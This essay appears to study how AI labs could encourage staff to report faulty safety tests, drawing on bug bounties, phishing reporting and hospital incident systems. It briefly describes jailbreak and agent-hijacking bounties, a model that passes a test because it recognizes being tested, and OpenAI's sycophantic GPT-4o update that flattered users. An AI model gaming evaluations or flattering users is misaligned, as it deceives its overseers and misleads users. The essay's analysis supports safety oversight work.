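The reward substantially improved the quality of the ideas. It increased the chance that HCL would share an idea with the client by 19 to 21 percentage points and the chance that HCL would accept it for implementation by 15 to 18 points. Gibbs and colleagues estimate that the reward also increased the share of employees willing to take part by almost 18 points. This estimate is less certain because more than 90% of employees submitted nothing, and they had to use a statistical model to separate employees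 who weren't looking for ideas from those who looked and had none. Each participant submitted fewer ideas, so the total didn't change.

Employees who had submitted ideas before the reward did not become less active or submit worse ones, so there was no sign that payment displaced their own motivation. In the 13 months after the reward ended, participation stayed higher than before the reward, but quality fell back to its old level.

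HCL compared simple averages for the two groups, wrongly concluded that the reward hadn't worked, and dropped it. After seeing the researchers' analysis, which adjusted for differences between the teams before the experiment, HCL introduced a similar scheme for the whole company. It also added points for each submission, although Gibbs and colleagues thought that rewarding submissions instead of accepted ideas would probably have brought in more ideas of lower quality.

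HCL also separated helping from judging. An employee's supervisor helped improve the idea, but a panel of senior executives, who typically didn't know the employee, decided whether to accept it. A lab could do the same by having an engineer's manager help her write up a fault and someone outside the department decide what it is worth. She would then have less reason to tell her manager what he wants to hear.

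The results may not fully apply to safety problems. HCL's employees were proposing improvements, which managers receive better than warnings, and an idea for a client seldom embarrasses a colleague. HCL also picked teams that were already using the website.

### Reporting suspicious e-mails without pay

Employees also report problems without payment when reporting is easy. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study of a company with more than 56,000 employees. About 21,000 of them had a button in their e-mail program for reporting phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The company also sent fake phishing messages to more than 14,000 employees to test their responses.

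Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for all 15 months. Between 30% and 40% of the reports about fake messages arrived within half an hour of delivery. In the last five months, the reports revealed 252 real phishing campaigns.

Apart from the fakes, staff reported 7,191 messages. About half were harmless and a third were spam, but software sorted most of them, leaving 689 for people to judge, about 1.5 a day. A lab could make reporting a faulty test just as easy, but checking those reports would take much longer, because no software can yet be trusted to decide alone whether a dangerous-capability test is sound.

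Because the company had sent the fake messages itself, it could calculate the capture rate, which employers seldom know. Employees who often used computers reported 22% of the fakes they received, and those who used them only for a specialized task reported 7.6%. Some of the employees who didn't report a fake presumably didn't recognize it as phishing, or just deleted it. A low capture rate matters less for phishing than for faulty safety tests, because many people receive the same phishing message and one report can protect everyone, while a faulty test may have only one reader.

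Few people reported their own mistakes. Of the employees who fell for a fake message and got no explanation afterwards, 6% reported it immediately. Many of the rest probably never realized they had made a mistake.

Employees who heard that they had correctly reported a malicious message went on to report more than employees who did not get this feedback. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the second group included people who had only ever reported harmless messages. The result is still consistent with the idea that a reply encourages further reports.

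A small prize made no detectable difference in a later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), which tested 4,554 employees with three fake phishing messages over six weeks. The company promised about a third of them a box of chocolates for correctly reporting phishing, but they did not report significantly more than the others. Few of the 25 employees who gave interviews remembered the offer, and almost all said it wouldn't influence them. One said, "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing". The study doesn't show what effect a $2,000 prize would have, but it suggests that a lab should make reporting quick before it spends money on prizes.

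### How people could cheat

In 2022 an employee of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other businesses, sought additional bounties for flaws that outside hunters had already reported. The employee's job was to check incoming reports, according to The Hacker News (2022), and the employee sent some of them anonymously to the affected customers, outside HackerOne's system.

The Stack reported that the employee contacted seven customers. One of them doubted that two hunters had found the same flaw independently and alerted HackerOne on 22 June. HackerOne identified the employee within 24 hours. It then traced the payments to link the employee to a false account, according to Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022). HackerOne dismissed the employee on 30 June.

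HackerOne said its access logs helped it investigate quickly. In its report, which Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* quotes, the company also promised more staff to watch for insider threats and better software to detect unusual access. A lab could take similar precautions by recording when each report arrives and who opens it, and by having someone other than the checker approve the payment.

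An engineer could also cheat by planting a fault in a test and collecting the reward for finding it. A lab can prevent this by not paying cash to anyone who wrote or approved the faulty work. The file's history usually shows who did. That rule also excludes an honest engineer who finds her own mistake, so the lab should promise not to punish her and should credit her for prompt reporting in her next review.

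Staff might hold back faults they find until a bounty opens. Schemes that run for only part of the year encourage this, and so do increases in rewards. Someone who found a flaw in one of Google's most sensitive systems in June 2024, and guessed that rewards were about to rise, could have tripled the maximum reward by waiting until July. To discourage waiting, a lab can keep its scheme open all year and, whenever it raises the rewards, pay the difference on reports from the previous few months.

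Splitting one fault into several reports is even easier. If an error in a shared set-up file breaks twelve tests, an engineer could file twelve reports. Anthropic's security bounty pays once for all the vulnerabilities that result from one underlying issue. A lab could also pay more when a fault affects more tests, so that the engineer gains by listing all twelve in one report.

Finally, an employee could tell a friend outside the company about a flaw, and the friend could claim a public bounty and share the money. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to declare that the work they submit is rightfully their own, but a dishonest friend could declare this falsely. The employer can check whether an employee looked at the same flaw shortly before the outside report arrived. It could also remove the motive by paying employees as much as outsiders, but that would make planting flaws more profitable.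 All four tricks pay better as rewards rise, which is another reason to keep internal rewards modest.

### Bounties for model flaws

Frontier labs now pay outsiders to report some flaws in their models' behavior. In March, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers problems such as AI agents taking harmful actions or leaking a user's private information (OpenAI, 2026). According to SecurityWeek, the program runs on Bugcrowd and follows the rules of OpenAI's existing security bounty, with some additions.

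The public program excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), but OpenAI runs separate contests for some of them. In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant who found a single prompt that defeated the model's biological safeguards on all five test questions. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for similar discoveries in a system it had not yet released (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Anthropic's regular security bounty covers only its infrastructure and code, and participants have to report problems with a model's responses to a separate email address.

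It is unclear whether employees can enter OpenAI's or Anthropic's bug bounty programs. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty doesn't mention employees, and Anthropic's security bounty rules of May 2026 have no clause about them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on an online forum, criticizes the labs' programs as too narrow in scope and ambition.

The scope is narrow partly because model flaws are harder to reproduce than software bugs. A typical bug appears every time someone follows the same steps, but a model can respond differently to the same prompt. For attacks that hijack an agent, OpenAI requires the behavior to occur at least half the time. This saves reviewers from investigating flukes but excludes rare failures. A model that does something dangerous in 1% of attempts will still do it about 10,000 times a day if there are a million attempts a day.

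Rare failures are hard to confirm. If a failure occurs 1% of the time, someone checking a report of it who repeats the prompt ten times has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never seeing it. They would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A lab's own staff can often run that many and keep the logs, so an internal bounty could accept much rarer failures than a public one.

People can also disagree about whether a response is a flaw, because nobody can write down in advance everything a model should and shouldn't do. Duplicate reports can be hard to identify, since two prompts may produce the same bad behavior for different reasons, and there may be no faulty line of code to show whether they share a cause. A flaw may not have a clear fix either. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI may pay if the report identifies "actionable, discrete remediation steps",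 but a tendency to deceive users might require retraining, which could change other behavior.

Internal bounties suit faulty safety tests better than they suit many model flaws. If an engineer finds that a tool never loaded during a test, she can point to the error in the logs, someone can correct the set-up file, and a rerun will show how much the score changes. Outsiders can't report such faults because they never see the logs, so a lab that wants to try an internal bounty could start there. The bounty would be most useful when nobody is to blame and reporting mainly takes time, for example when an overnight update removed the tool. It would help her little if her department head had told the team to skip the log check, because he would already know about the risk and she would still have to challenge him.

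## What do hospital reporting systems show about what staff report?

Hospitals offer better evidence on reporting than internal bug bounties do, because researchers can compare what staff reported with what patients' records show. A hospital typically asks any staff member who sees a patient harmed or nearly harmed to fill in a form. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), reproduces one of these forms. An employee logged it five minutes after a patient fell in a bathroom. It records that the patient had got up without help, had rib pain and was already considered at high risk of falling.

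The system either alerts the relevant managers to a report or stores it for the hospital's safety staff, who usually look through new reports every day or at the end of each shift. They investigate the events they think they can learn from. An investigation may be an informal conversation on the ward or a root-cause analysis, which is a structured search for everything that contributed to the event.

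Hospitals borrowed much of their approach to reporting from aviation and other industries that study near misses. *Reporting and Preventing Medical Mishaps* (Barach and Small, 2000) explains why near misses are useful to study. They happen between 3 and 300 times as often as events that cause harm, so hospitals have more to learn from. Staff also have less reason to fear a lawsuit, because nobody has been hurt. A near miss can also show what worked. If a pharmacist notices a tenfold overdose before it reaches the patient, the hospital learns both how the mistake arose and which check caught it.

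### Better-led units recorded more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. The paper opens with a nurse who found a heart surgery patient receiving lidocaine, which steadies the heartbeat, instead of heparin, which prevents blood clots. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient since the prescription. Edmondson wanted to know why some teams catch such mistakes better than others.

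The study covered eight randomly chosen units in two city teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators read patients' charts and visited the units every day. They also collected confidential written reports from staff. They counted preventable errors that had harmed patients and errors that could have. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in the hospital for one day). Edmondson separately sent a survey about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

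Units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly had more detected errors. The correlation between error rates and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the eight units in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. Error rates correlated about as strongly with the quality of working relationships and the unit's perceived performance. Either good managers caused more mistakes, which seems unlikely, or their staff hid fewer of them.

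A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed and interviewed staff in each unit and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, staff in the units that reported the most mistakes said it was normal to document them, and one said "you are never afraid to tell the nurse manager".

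Edmondson also separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors the investigators also found in charts, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance with only eight units. If good managers caused more mistakes, the charts should have shown it too. Unpreventable harm from drugs was unrelated to leadership, which makes it less likely that the better-led units had sicker patients.

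The evidence for the explanation is indirect. Survey scores for willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rates, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledges that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected, so we can't tell from it whether open units make fewer mistakes. Edmondson suspected that they might.

A manager who relies on error reports may help the wrong team. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors a month and records 15, while another makes 40 and records eight. Anyone comparing only the records would conclude that the second unit is safer. Comparisons over time have the same problem, as with the factory whose recorded injuries fell after it introduced a bonus. If a lab's reports of faulty tests double from one quarter to the next, its staff may have become more candid. An executive who treats the rise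 as a failure gives them a reason to report less.

### How much hospitals miss

To estimate what share of problems a reporting system captures, researchers need a count that doesn't depend on what staff chose to report. HHS OIG started with 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. Nurses and coding specialists screened the patients' records. Doctors then reviewed 420 suspicious cases and identified 302 instances of harm from medical care. The hospitals provided information on 293 of these instances, and their reporting systems had captured 40 of the 293, or about 14%.

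Staff were no more likely to report serious harm than other harm. They reported only two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death. They reported every fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Falls are sudden and obvious, and hospitals train staff to report them. An infection develops over days, and staff may regard it as an ordinary complication.

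Hospital administrators thought that staff had not recognized most of the unreported events as something to report. These made up 62% of all the events. Often nobody had made a visible mistake, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported, and the administrators suspected that staff had been too busy or had assumed a colleague would report them. The administrators were guessing about other people's reasons and might not have known about any fear of punishment. But their own instructions were vague. The administrators HHS OIG interviewed wanted staff to report all harm, yet none of their hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

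The inspector general repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) found that hospitals had missed 49% of the events. According to a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (HHS OIG, 2025), hospitals answered questions about 266 events and had definitely captured 94, or 35%. It was unclear whether they had captured the remaining 16%.

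The new figure is much higher than 14%, but it also counts events that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring had flagged 40%. Hospitals may have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming more willing to report it. Definitions also remained a problem, since staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. Several hospitals required a report only after serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

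Studies that count errors rather than harm find that staff report a much smaller share. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), audited 3,291 patient records at two teaching hospitals in Sydney and found 12,567 prescribing errors. Staff had reported about 1.2 of every 1,000. Researchers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses of medicine and saw at least one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, in 27.4% of them. Staff reported none of these errors.

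Most of the prescribing errors were minor, but 539 were likely to harm a patient. According to Macquarie University's summary of the study, the records showed that staff had noticed 118 of the 539 (22%) and reported seven, which is about 6% of those they noticed and 1.3% of the total. Even if staff had reported every dangerous error they noticed, the reporting system would have captured only 22% of the 539. A reward for reporting can't raise the share above that unless it also makes people look harder. Staff may have noticed more errors than the records show, because someone who corrects a wrong dose may leave no trace of it.

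A later study at two Australian children's hospitals produced similar results. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) found 40 prescribing errors that had harmed children. Staff had noticed seven of them and reported four.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Number | Captured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, 2012 | Harm to Medicare patients | 293 | 40 | 14% |
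| HHS OIG, 2025 | Harm to Medicare patients, including cases found by other surveillance | 266 | 94 | 35%, or up to 51% with the unclear cases |
| Westbrook and colleagues | All prescribing errors | 12,567 | about 15 | 0.1% |
| Macquarie University | Prescribing errors likely to cause harm | 539 | 7 | 1.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Prescribing errors that harmed a child | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Li and colleagues | Errors in giving medicine that harmed a child | 144 | 0 | 0% |

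The estimates differ mainly because the studies use different denominators. The US studies count harm, which somebody is more likely to notice than a harmless error, and they include harm that nobody could have prevented. The Australian studies count errors, including thousands that had no effect on the patient. An auditor who searches hard for small mistakes will find more of them, and will therefore calculate that the same staff reported a smaller share. An AI lab would also have to choose whether to count every bug in its tests or only those that could change a decision to release a model.

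Westbrook's study also supports Edmondson's warning about comparing counts. The hospital with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors, so a regulator who assumed that more reports meant more errors would have ranked the two hospitals in the wrong order. The study compared only two hospitals, so this could be a coincidence.

### Nurses report more than doctors

Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 US study. They also filed most incident reports in the Australian state figures that *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reviews. They spend more time at the bedside, and their hospitals train them to report many of the problems they see there, such as falls and bedsores.

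Doctors see different kinds of problems. When trainee doctors do file reports, they more often describe problems with diagnosis, ordering tests, delays, or handing a patient over to another team. Nurses would have no way to notice many of these. A hospital that receives few reports from doctors may therefore conclude that falls are its main problem. The same could happen at a lab if the engineers who run the computing systems report every crash, while researchers rarely report a test that ran smoothly but measured the wrong thing.

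Trainees, including residents (doctors training in a specialty), have several reasons not to report. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* (Vijayan and Limon, 2022) lists lack of time, tedious forms, fear of punishment, hearing nothing back, and the perception that trainees are only there temporarily. Because trainees report so little, hospitals have tested ways to encourage reporting among them.

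### What made trainee doctors report more

*Improving Resident and Fellow Engagement in Patient Safety* (Turner, Bae and colleagues, 2018) describes a safety program at Duke University's hospitals that included payments to trainees. Trainees received the payment if the people in their training program averaged two reports each a year, and 57% qualified. In the year before the safety program, trainees filed 74 of the hospitals' 16,498 reports, less than 0.5%. They filed 1,288 in its first year, or 7% of all reports, and 1,234 and 1,350 in the next two years.

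Besides offering money, Duke's hospitals gave trainees a training module, put a link to the reporting system on a web page they already used, and sent out scorecards comparing the training programs. In *Incentives Can Drive Change in Residents' Patient Care*, a commentary on the study, Rumack supports incentives but considers it unreasonable to expect them to work alone. Rumack also describes a similar scheme in San Francisco, where trainees were frustrated by hospital-wide goals that their specialty couldn't affect. They became more engaged once each program had its own goals.

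An earlier scheme in Oregon offered trainees a retirement contribution worth 1.5% of their salary and ran a campaign to educate them about reporting. *A novel approach to increase residents' involvement in reporting adverse events* (Scott, Weimer and English, 2011) found that reports rose to 5.6 times their previous level. Again, this result doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the campaign.

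A children's hospital in California introduced its changes one at a time. Its 39 trainees had been filing 0.6 reports a month on average. Vijayan and Limon describe four phases over 30 months:

- lectures on what to report and how, during which the average rose to 5.8 a month;
- a monthly count of trainees' reports on the scorecard that the chief executive showed the board, 8.8;
- a personal reply to each trainee, with thanks and news of what the hospital had done, 12.3;
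- a $10 prize for the best proposed solution to a reported problem, 16.6.

Vijayan and Limon credit the replies with the largest effect, but the averages don't clearly support this. Reports increased most with the lectures and were already rising when the replies began. Vijayan and Limon also write that reports didn't increase further after the prize began, but their table shows an increase of more than four a month. No difference between one phase and the next was statistically significant. Still, reports rose from almost none to more than a dozen a month before the hospital offered anyone money, and the higher level lasted for six months after the study.

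Other hospitals have also increased reporting without paying staff. One gave trainees a safety orientation and a simpler reporting system, and their reports increased by 230%, according to *Adverse event reporting* (Tevis, Schmocker and Wetterneck, 2020). Another invited senior leaders to describe their own errors at a hospital-wide conference, because trainees had complained that their supervisors set no example. *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents* found that more trainees filed reports and that the increase generally lasted for nine months. Just telling trainees to report doesn't seem to be enough. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarizes a study in which a hospital tried this without success.

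Some hospitals give "good catch" awards to staff who stop an error before it reaches a patient. *The Good Catch Pilot Program* (Mick, Wood and Massey, 2007) describes a six-month pilot with nurses at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital renamed near misses "good catches", added a safety report at the end of each shift, and had executives reward the teams that took part. Reports of potential errors rose many times over during the pilot. The new name may have helped by itself, because it describes the reporter as someone who prevented harm, but the hospital made all three changes together, so the name's effect can't be isolated.

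All these studies measured success mainly by the number of reports. That number can rise because staff report serious problems they used to keep quiet about, or because trainees report trivial ones, such as a missing pillow, to meet a target. Duke's target rewarded both kinds of report equally. The $10 prize in California rewarded quality, but trainees found it difficult to come up with good solutions. A lab that copied the prize might reinforce the belief that staff shouldn't raise a problem unless they have a solution.

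The payment schemes also don't show what happens when the money stops. Duke's three years of high numbers came while its program was running. At HCL, an Indian company that rewarded employees' ideas, participation stayed higher after the reward ended, but the quality of the ideas fell back. A hospital could test whether this also happens with safety reports by ending payments in half its training programs and having reviewers grade reports without knowing which half they came from.

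### Drawing a line between mistakes and recklessness

Forms and prizes do little to encourage reporting by staff who expect to be punished. Many hospitals have tried to reduce that fear by adopting a "just culture", which excuses honest mistakes but keeps sanctions for recklessness or concealment. Sanctions remain because complete forgiveness would also protect, for example, a surgeon who operated drunk.

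David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, developed the version best known in American hospitals. It distinguishes three kinds of behavior. A human error is a slip, such as picking up the wrong vial, and the manager should console the person who made it. At-risk behavior is a risky habit that no longer feels risky, such as not scanning patients' wristbands because the scanner is slow. The manager should coach the person and, ideally, replace the scanner. Reckless behavior means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason, and it can justify punishment. How badly the patient was hurt should not affect the category, since the same slip can kill one patient and leave another unharmed.

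In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason proposed a series of questions for deciding such cases. The manager first asks whether the person intended harm, was impaired by alcohol or drugs, or knowingly broke a workable safety rule. If the answer to all three is no, the manager applies the substitution test by asking whether a peer with similar training would probably have done the same in the same situation. If so, there is little point in blaming the individual, because a replacement would make the same mistake. If not, the manager should still ask whether poor training explains the mistake.

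An engineer who broke a safety test by copying a faulty template would easily pass this test, since her colleagues would probably have copied it too. The department head who told the team to skip the log check is harder to judge. He knew the team normally did the check, but if every other department head skips it before a launch, his peers would have done the same. That may be a reason not to punish him alone, but it also means the lab has a dangerous habit in every department, so it needs to change the schedule or make the check impossible to skip.

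Evaluations of just culture offer encouraging evidence that it helps staff, but weaker evidence that it improves safety. Mersey Care, a public health service trust that provides mental health and community care in the Liverpool area, introduced its version in 2016. After an incident, it tries to ask who has been hurt and what they need before it asks who broke a rule. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, found that suspensions and dismissals fell and staff reported more adverse events. They estimated that the new approach saved about £2.5 million a year, or roughly 2% of labor costs. But they had no comparison trust, and their estimate assumes that half of the total savings came from the new approach and the rest from other improvements.

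Staff may not notice a difference when their hospital adopts a just culture policy. Edwards (2018), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*, found that most hospitals that answered a survey had adopted just culture. Yet in national surveys, hospital staff continued to describe the response to errors as punitive.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who also worked on the Mersey Care evaluation, identified a possible reason in *Just Culture: Who Gets to Draw the Line?* (2009). Someone has to judge whether an act was an error or reckless, and that person usually has power over the employee. Managers may judge an act more harshly when they know it ended badly, regardless of the policy. They may also have created the conditions that led to it. A nurse who expects an unfair decision has reason to keep quiet, even if the policy's categories are reasonable.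 At a lab, a department head who ordered a shortcut should not decide whether the engineer who took it was reckless. A small panel that includes engineers from other teams would be more credible, especially if it published summaries of its decisions so that staff could see how it distinguished errors from recklessness.

### Did more reports make patients safer?

There is little evidence that reporting reduced harm to patients. In October 2008, 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients came to harm, and ten years later about a quarter did, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. Over the same period, hospitals' systems captured a larger share of the harm. The comparison gives no sign of a large benefit, but it can't show what reporting achieved, because hospital care changed in many other ways and the harm rate might have risen without reporting.

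One likely reason is that hospitals do little with most of the reports they receive. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy or practice after five, fewer than 2% of all 293 events. The 2025 follow-up had enough information to trace the response to 48 captured events. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals investigated 17 of these and made improvements after 11.

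Some inaction is reasonable. Administrators told HHS OIG that many events were isolated, or that the hospital already had good precautions against them. A patient can develop a bedsore despite a special mattress and a strict turning schedule. But a recurring problem is hard to recognize from one report. Three of the five changes in the 2012 study came after staff reviewed several events together, so a large collection of reports can be useful if somebody looks for patterns in it. Hospitals made patterns harder to find by keeping reports in separate systems. Staff had entered 11 of the 40 reports in specialized departmental systems, such as infection logs, and the central safety staff often learned of these only from periodic summaries.

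A 2005 US law created patient safety organizations, which collect reports from many hospitals to find patterns and advise the hospitals on what to change. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the program had fallen short in promoting learning and improvement nationally.

Carl Macrae, who studied incident investigation in airlines, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that hospitals collect too many reports and do too little with them. He thought they had copied aviation's reporting systems without giving enough attention to the investigation that makes reports useful. Managers then treat a high number of reports as an achievement, while staff who hear nothing back conclude that reporting is pointless. On this view, a hospital would do better to investigate a few revealing events thoroughly than to gather thousands of reports it can only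 categorize.

Staff filling in a report form often can't tell which events are revealing. If a hospital asks for only important reports, a junior nurse may decide that hers isn't important enough. It is safer to accept every report and be selective about investigations, as long as each reporter gets a reply. Choosing what to investigate needs care, because the most visible problems are not always the most dangerous. Some administrators worried that under-reporting steered money towards preventing falls and away from preventing blood clots, which develop slowly and are easier to miss. A lab that set its priorities by the number of reports could likewise spend most of its time on tests that crash, and very little on a test that runs without errors while the model behaves well because it recognizes the test.

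## Do blameless postmortems make people more open?

Hospitals learned little from many of their incident reports because they investigated so few of them. Software companies often investigate an incident with a blameless postmortem, which looks for causes without punishing anyone. Google's *Postmortem Culture* traces the idea to healthcare and aviation. It is a chapter from the first edition of *Site Reliability Engineering*, the company's handbook on running online services, which Google has since completely rewritten. John Allspaw, an engineering executive at the online marketplace Etsy, described his company's version in 2012 in *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

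A postmortem normally starts once somebody knows that something went wrong, so it can't reveal a problem that everyone has kept quiet about. Its immediate purpose is to get the people involved to tell the whole story. If the postmortem doesn't harm them, their colleagues may report the next problem sooner.

### From trigger to repair

Google's teams decide in advance which events call for a postmortem. Common triggers are an outage that users notice, any data loss, a slow repair, an on-call engineer stepping in (for example, to undo a release), and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem before any alarm did. Anyone with a stake in the event can also request a postmortem. The faulty safety test in the earlier example would qualify as a monitoring failure, since an engineer found it by reading logs.

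One person owns the postmortem, and everyone involved helps to write it. They set out what happened and when, how much damage it did, what caused it and how they recovered. Senior engineers then check whether the causes are covered in enough depth and the repairs have the right priority. The owner then shares it as widely as possible, by default with the whole company. A second Google chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, recommends sharing postmortems quickly. Its model postmortem circulated within a week of the incident's end, while its bad example took four months, during which the incident happened again.

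The second chapter's example is a real outage at Google. Software for retiring a rack of servers erased their disks but failed at a later step, so staff ran the process again. The list of machines to erase was now empty, and a bug made the software respond to an empty list by erasing every machine of that kind worldwide, which took only minutes. Few users noticed because Google had spare capacity elsewhere, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

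Google's better version of the postmortem focuses on why one command could reach so many machines, whereas a bad one would blame whoever reran the process and tell staff to be more careful. Each action in Google's version has an owner, a tracking number, a priority and a verifiable end point. Three years later, a similar fault took some of these machines out of service but did far less damage, which Google credits to the earlier repairs.

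Google considers a postmortem without actions ineffective. Etsy puts less emphasis on repairs. Its guide for the people who run its review meetings (Etsy, 2016) describes the meeting as mainly a chance to learn, because a team in a hurry to fix something tends to settle on the cause it already had in mind. A lab could do both by discussing the incident one day and choosing repairs the next.

Both companies also reward openness. One Google engineer took down a critical service with a new release and undid the release within four minutes. He received two small cash bonuses from colleagues, and thousands of staff applauded when he described the incident at a company meeting. Etsy gives a three-armed sweater every year to whoever made the most surprising error, according to Ethical Systems' *ETSY*. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that Etsy staff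 have also e-mailed colleagues to describe their own mistakes and warn against repeating them. But a mistake that someone fixed in four minutes is easier to applaud than one that went unnoticed for three weeks, and the engineer who made the second kind has more reason to keep quiet.

### What only the person involved can tell

Allspaw asks engineers to recount what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Computer logs can show most of what they did and when, but little of the rest. An engineer who expects a reprimand has reason to leave these details out. Managers then know less about how people really work, the cause remains, and somebody else makes the same mistake.

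Etsy's guide gives an example based on real meeting notes. An engineer, Phil, had released a change that caused a nine-minute outage. He apologized and said he hadn't been paying attention, and the group was ready to record "engineer error". The person running the meeting asked him to go back over his steps. Two colleagues had approved the change, and Phil had then checked the automated test results, which he remembered as showing zero failures. When he put the results page on the screen, a colleague read the number as eight. Most people in the room had seen a zero, because the small slanted font put slashes through its zeros, making them look like eights.

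Nobody was threatening Phil in that meeting, but he still blamed himself, which would have hidden the cause. Self-blame can end an inquiry as effectively as a denial. So a blameless postmortem needs someone to ask good questions as well as a promise not to punish anyone. At a lab, the questioner should come from outside the department that had the incident.

Allspaw argues that engineers are still accountable in a blameless postmortem, because they have to explain their error and help prevent another. In terms of the economic model of self-reporting, a blameless postmortem removes the sanction for a mistake that someone admits. That person still has to spend time on the postmortem, possibly a lot, and colleagues may privately think less of them.

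### Surveys, debriefs and the missing experiment

Google says its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but neither chapter gives data. The best-known wider evidence comes from DORA, a research group now at Google that runs a yearly survey of people who work in software. It measures culture by asking whether respondents agree with statements based on the work of the sociologist Ron Westrum, such as that people who bring bad news are not punished and that failures lead to inquiry. DORA has repeatedly found that respondents who agree with these statements also report better software delivery. Its 2023 report put organizational performance 30% higher in cultures of this kind.

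These surveys can't show that the culture caused the performance. The same person usually rates both at the same time, and someone who is happy at work may rate both generously. Good performance may also improve the culture, because managers find it easier to be calm about failure when the company is doing well. Skilled engineers or a generous budget could improve both. Repeating the survey every year makes the correlation more certain but doesn't rule out any of these explanations. The questions also cover the culture as a whole, so a team could score well without ever writing a postmortem.

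Experiments on team debriefs give better evidence of cause. In a debrief, people discuss a task they have just finished and what they would do differently. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who had a debrief did better than about 75% of those who had none. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies and found a slightly larger effect, 0.79.

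These effects are large, but they are on performance and learning, often in training or simulations, where admitting a mistake carries little risk. The studies usually compared a debrief with no debrief, so the results are better evidence for holding a review than for making it blameless. We can't tell from them whether people disclosed more.

*Error Management in Audit Firms* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2014) came closer to measuring disclosure. It found that auditors were more willing to report errors they had discovered when their office treated errors as something to learn from than when it punished errors. An auditor who finds a mistake in a colleague's file is in a similar position to an engineer who finds one in a colleague's test. But the auditors were responding to a scenario, and people may be more willing to report errors in a scenario than at work. Edmondson's hospital study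 looked at real errors, and more of them came to light under supportive managers, but it did not test any particular kind of review. No one seems to have run the experiment a lab would most want, which would randomly assign teams to blameless or ordinary reviews and count what they disclosed.

### When testers speak up and the numbers win

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, began to reverse it the following Monday, and had published a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by the end of that week.

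The update combined several changes to the model's training that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The results of its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it.

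Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The testers had spoken up, so rewarding reports or promising protection would have changed nothing. Their warning failed when somebody had to weigh it against other evidence. The testers' impression was hard to compare with a percentage from a user trial, and that percentage was less independent than it seemed. The trial measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery, so it was bound to favor a flattering model.

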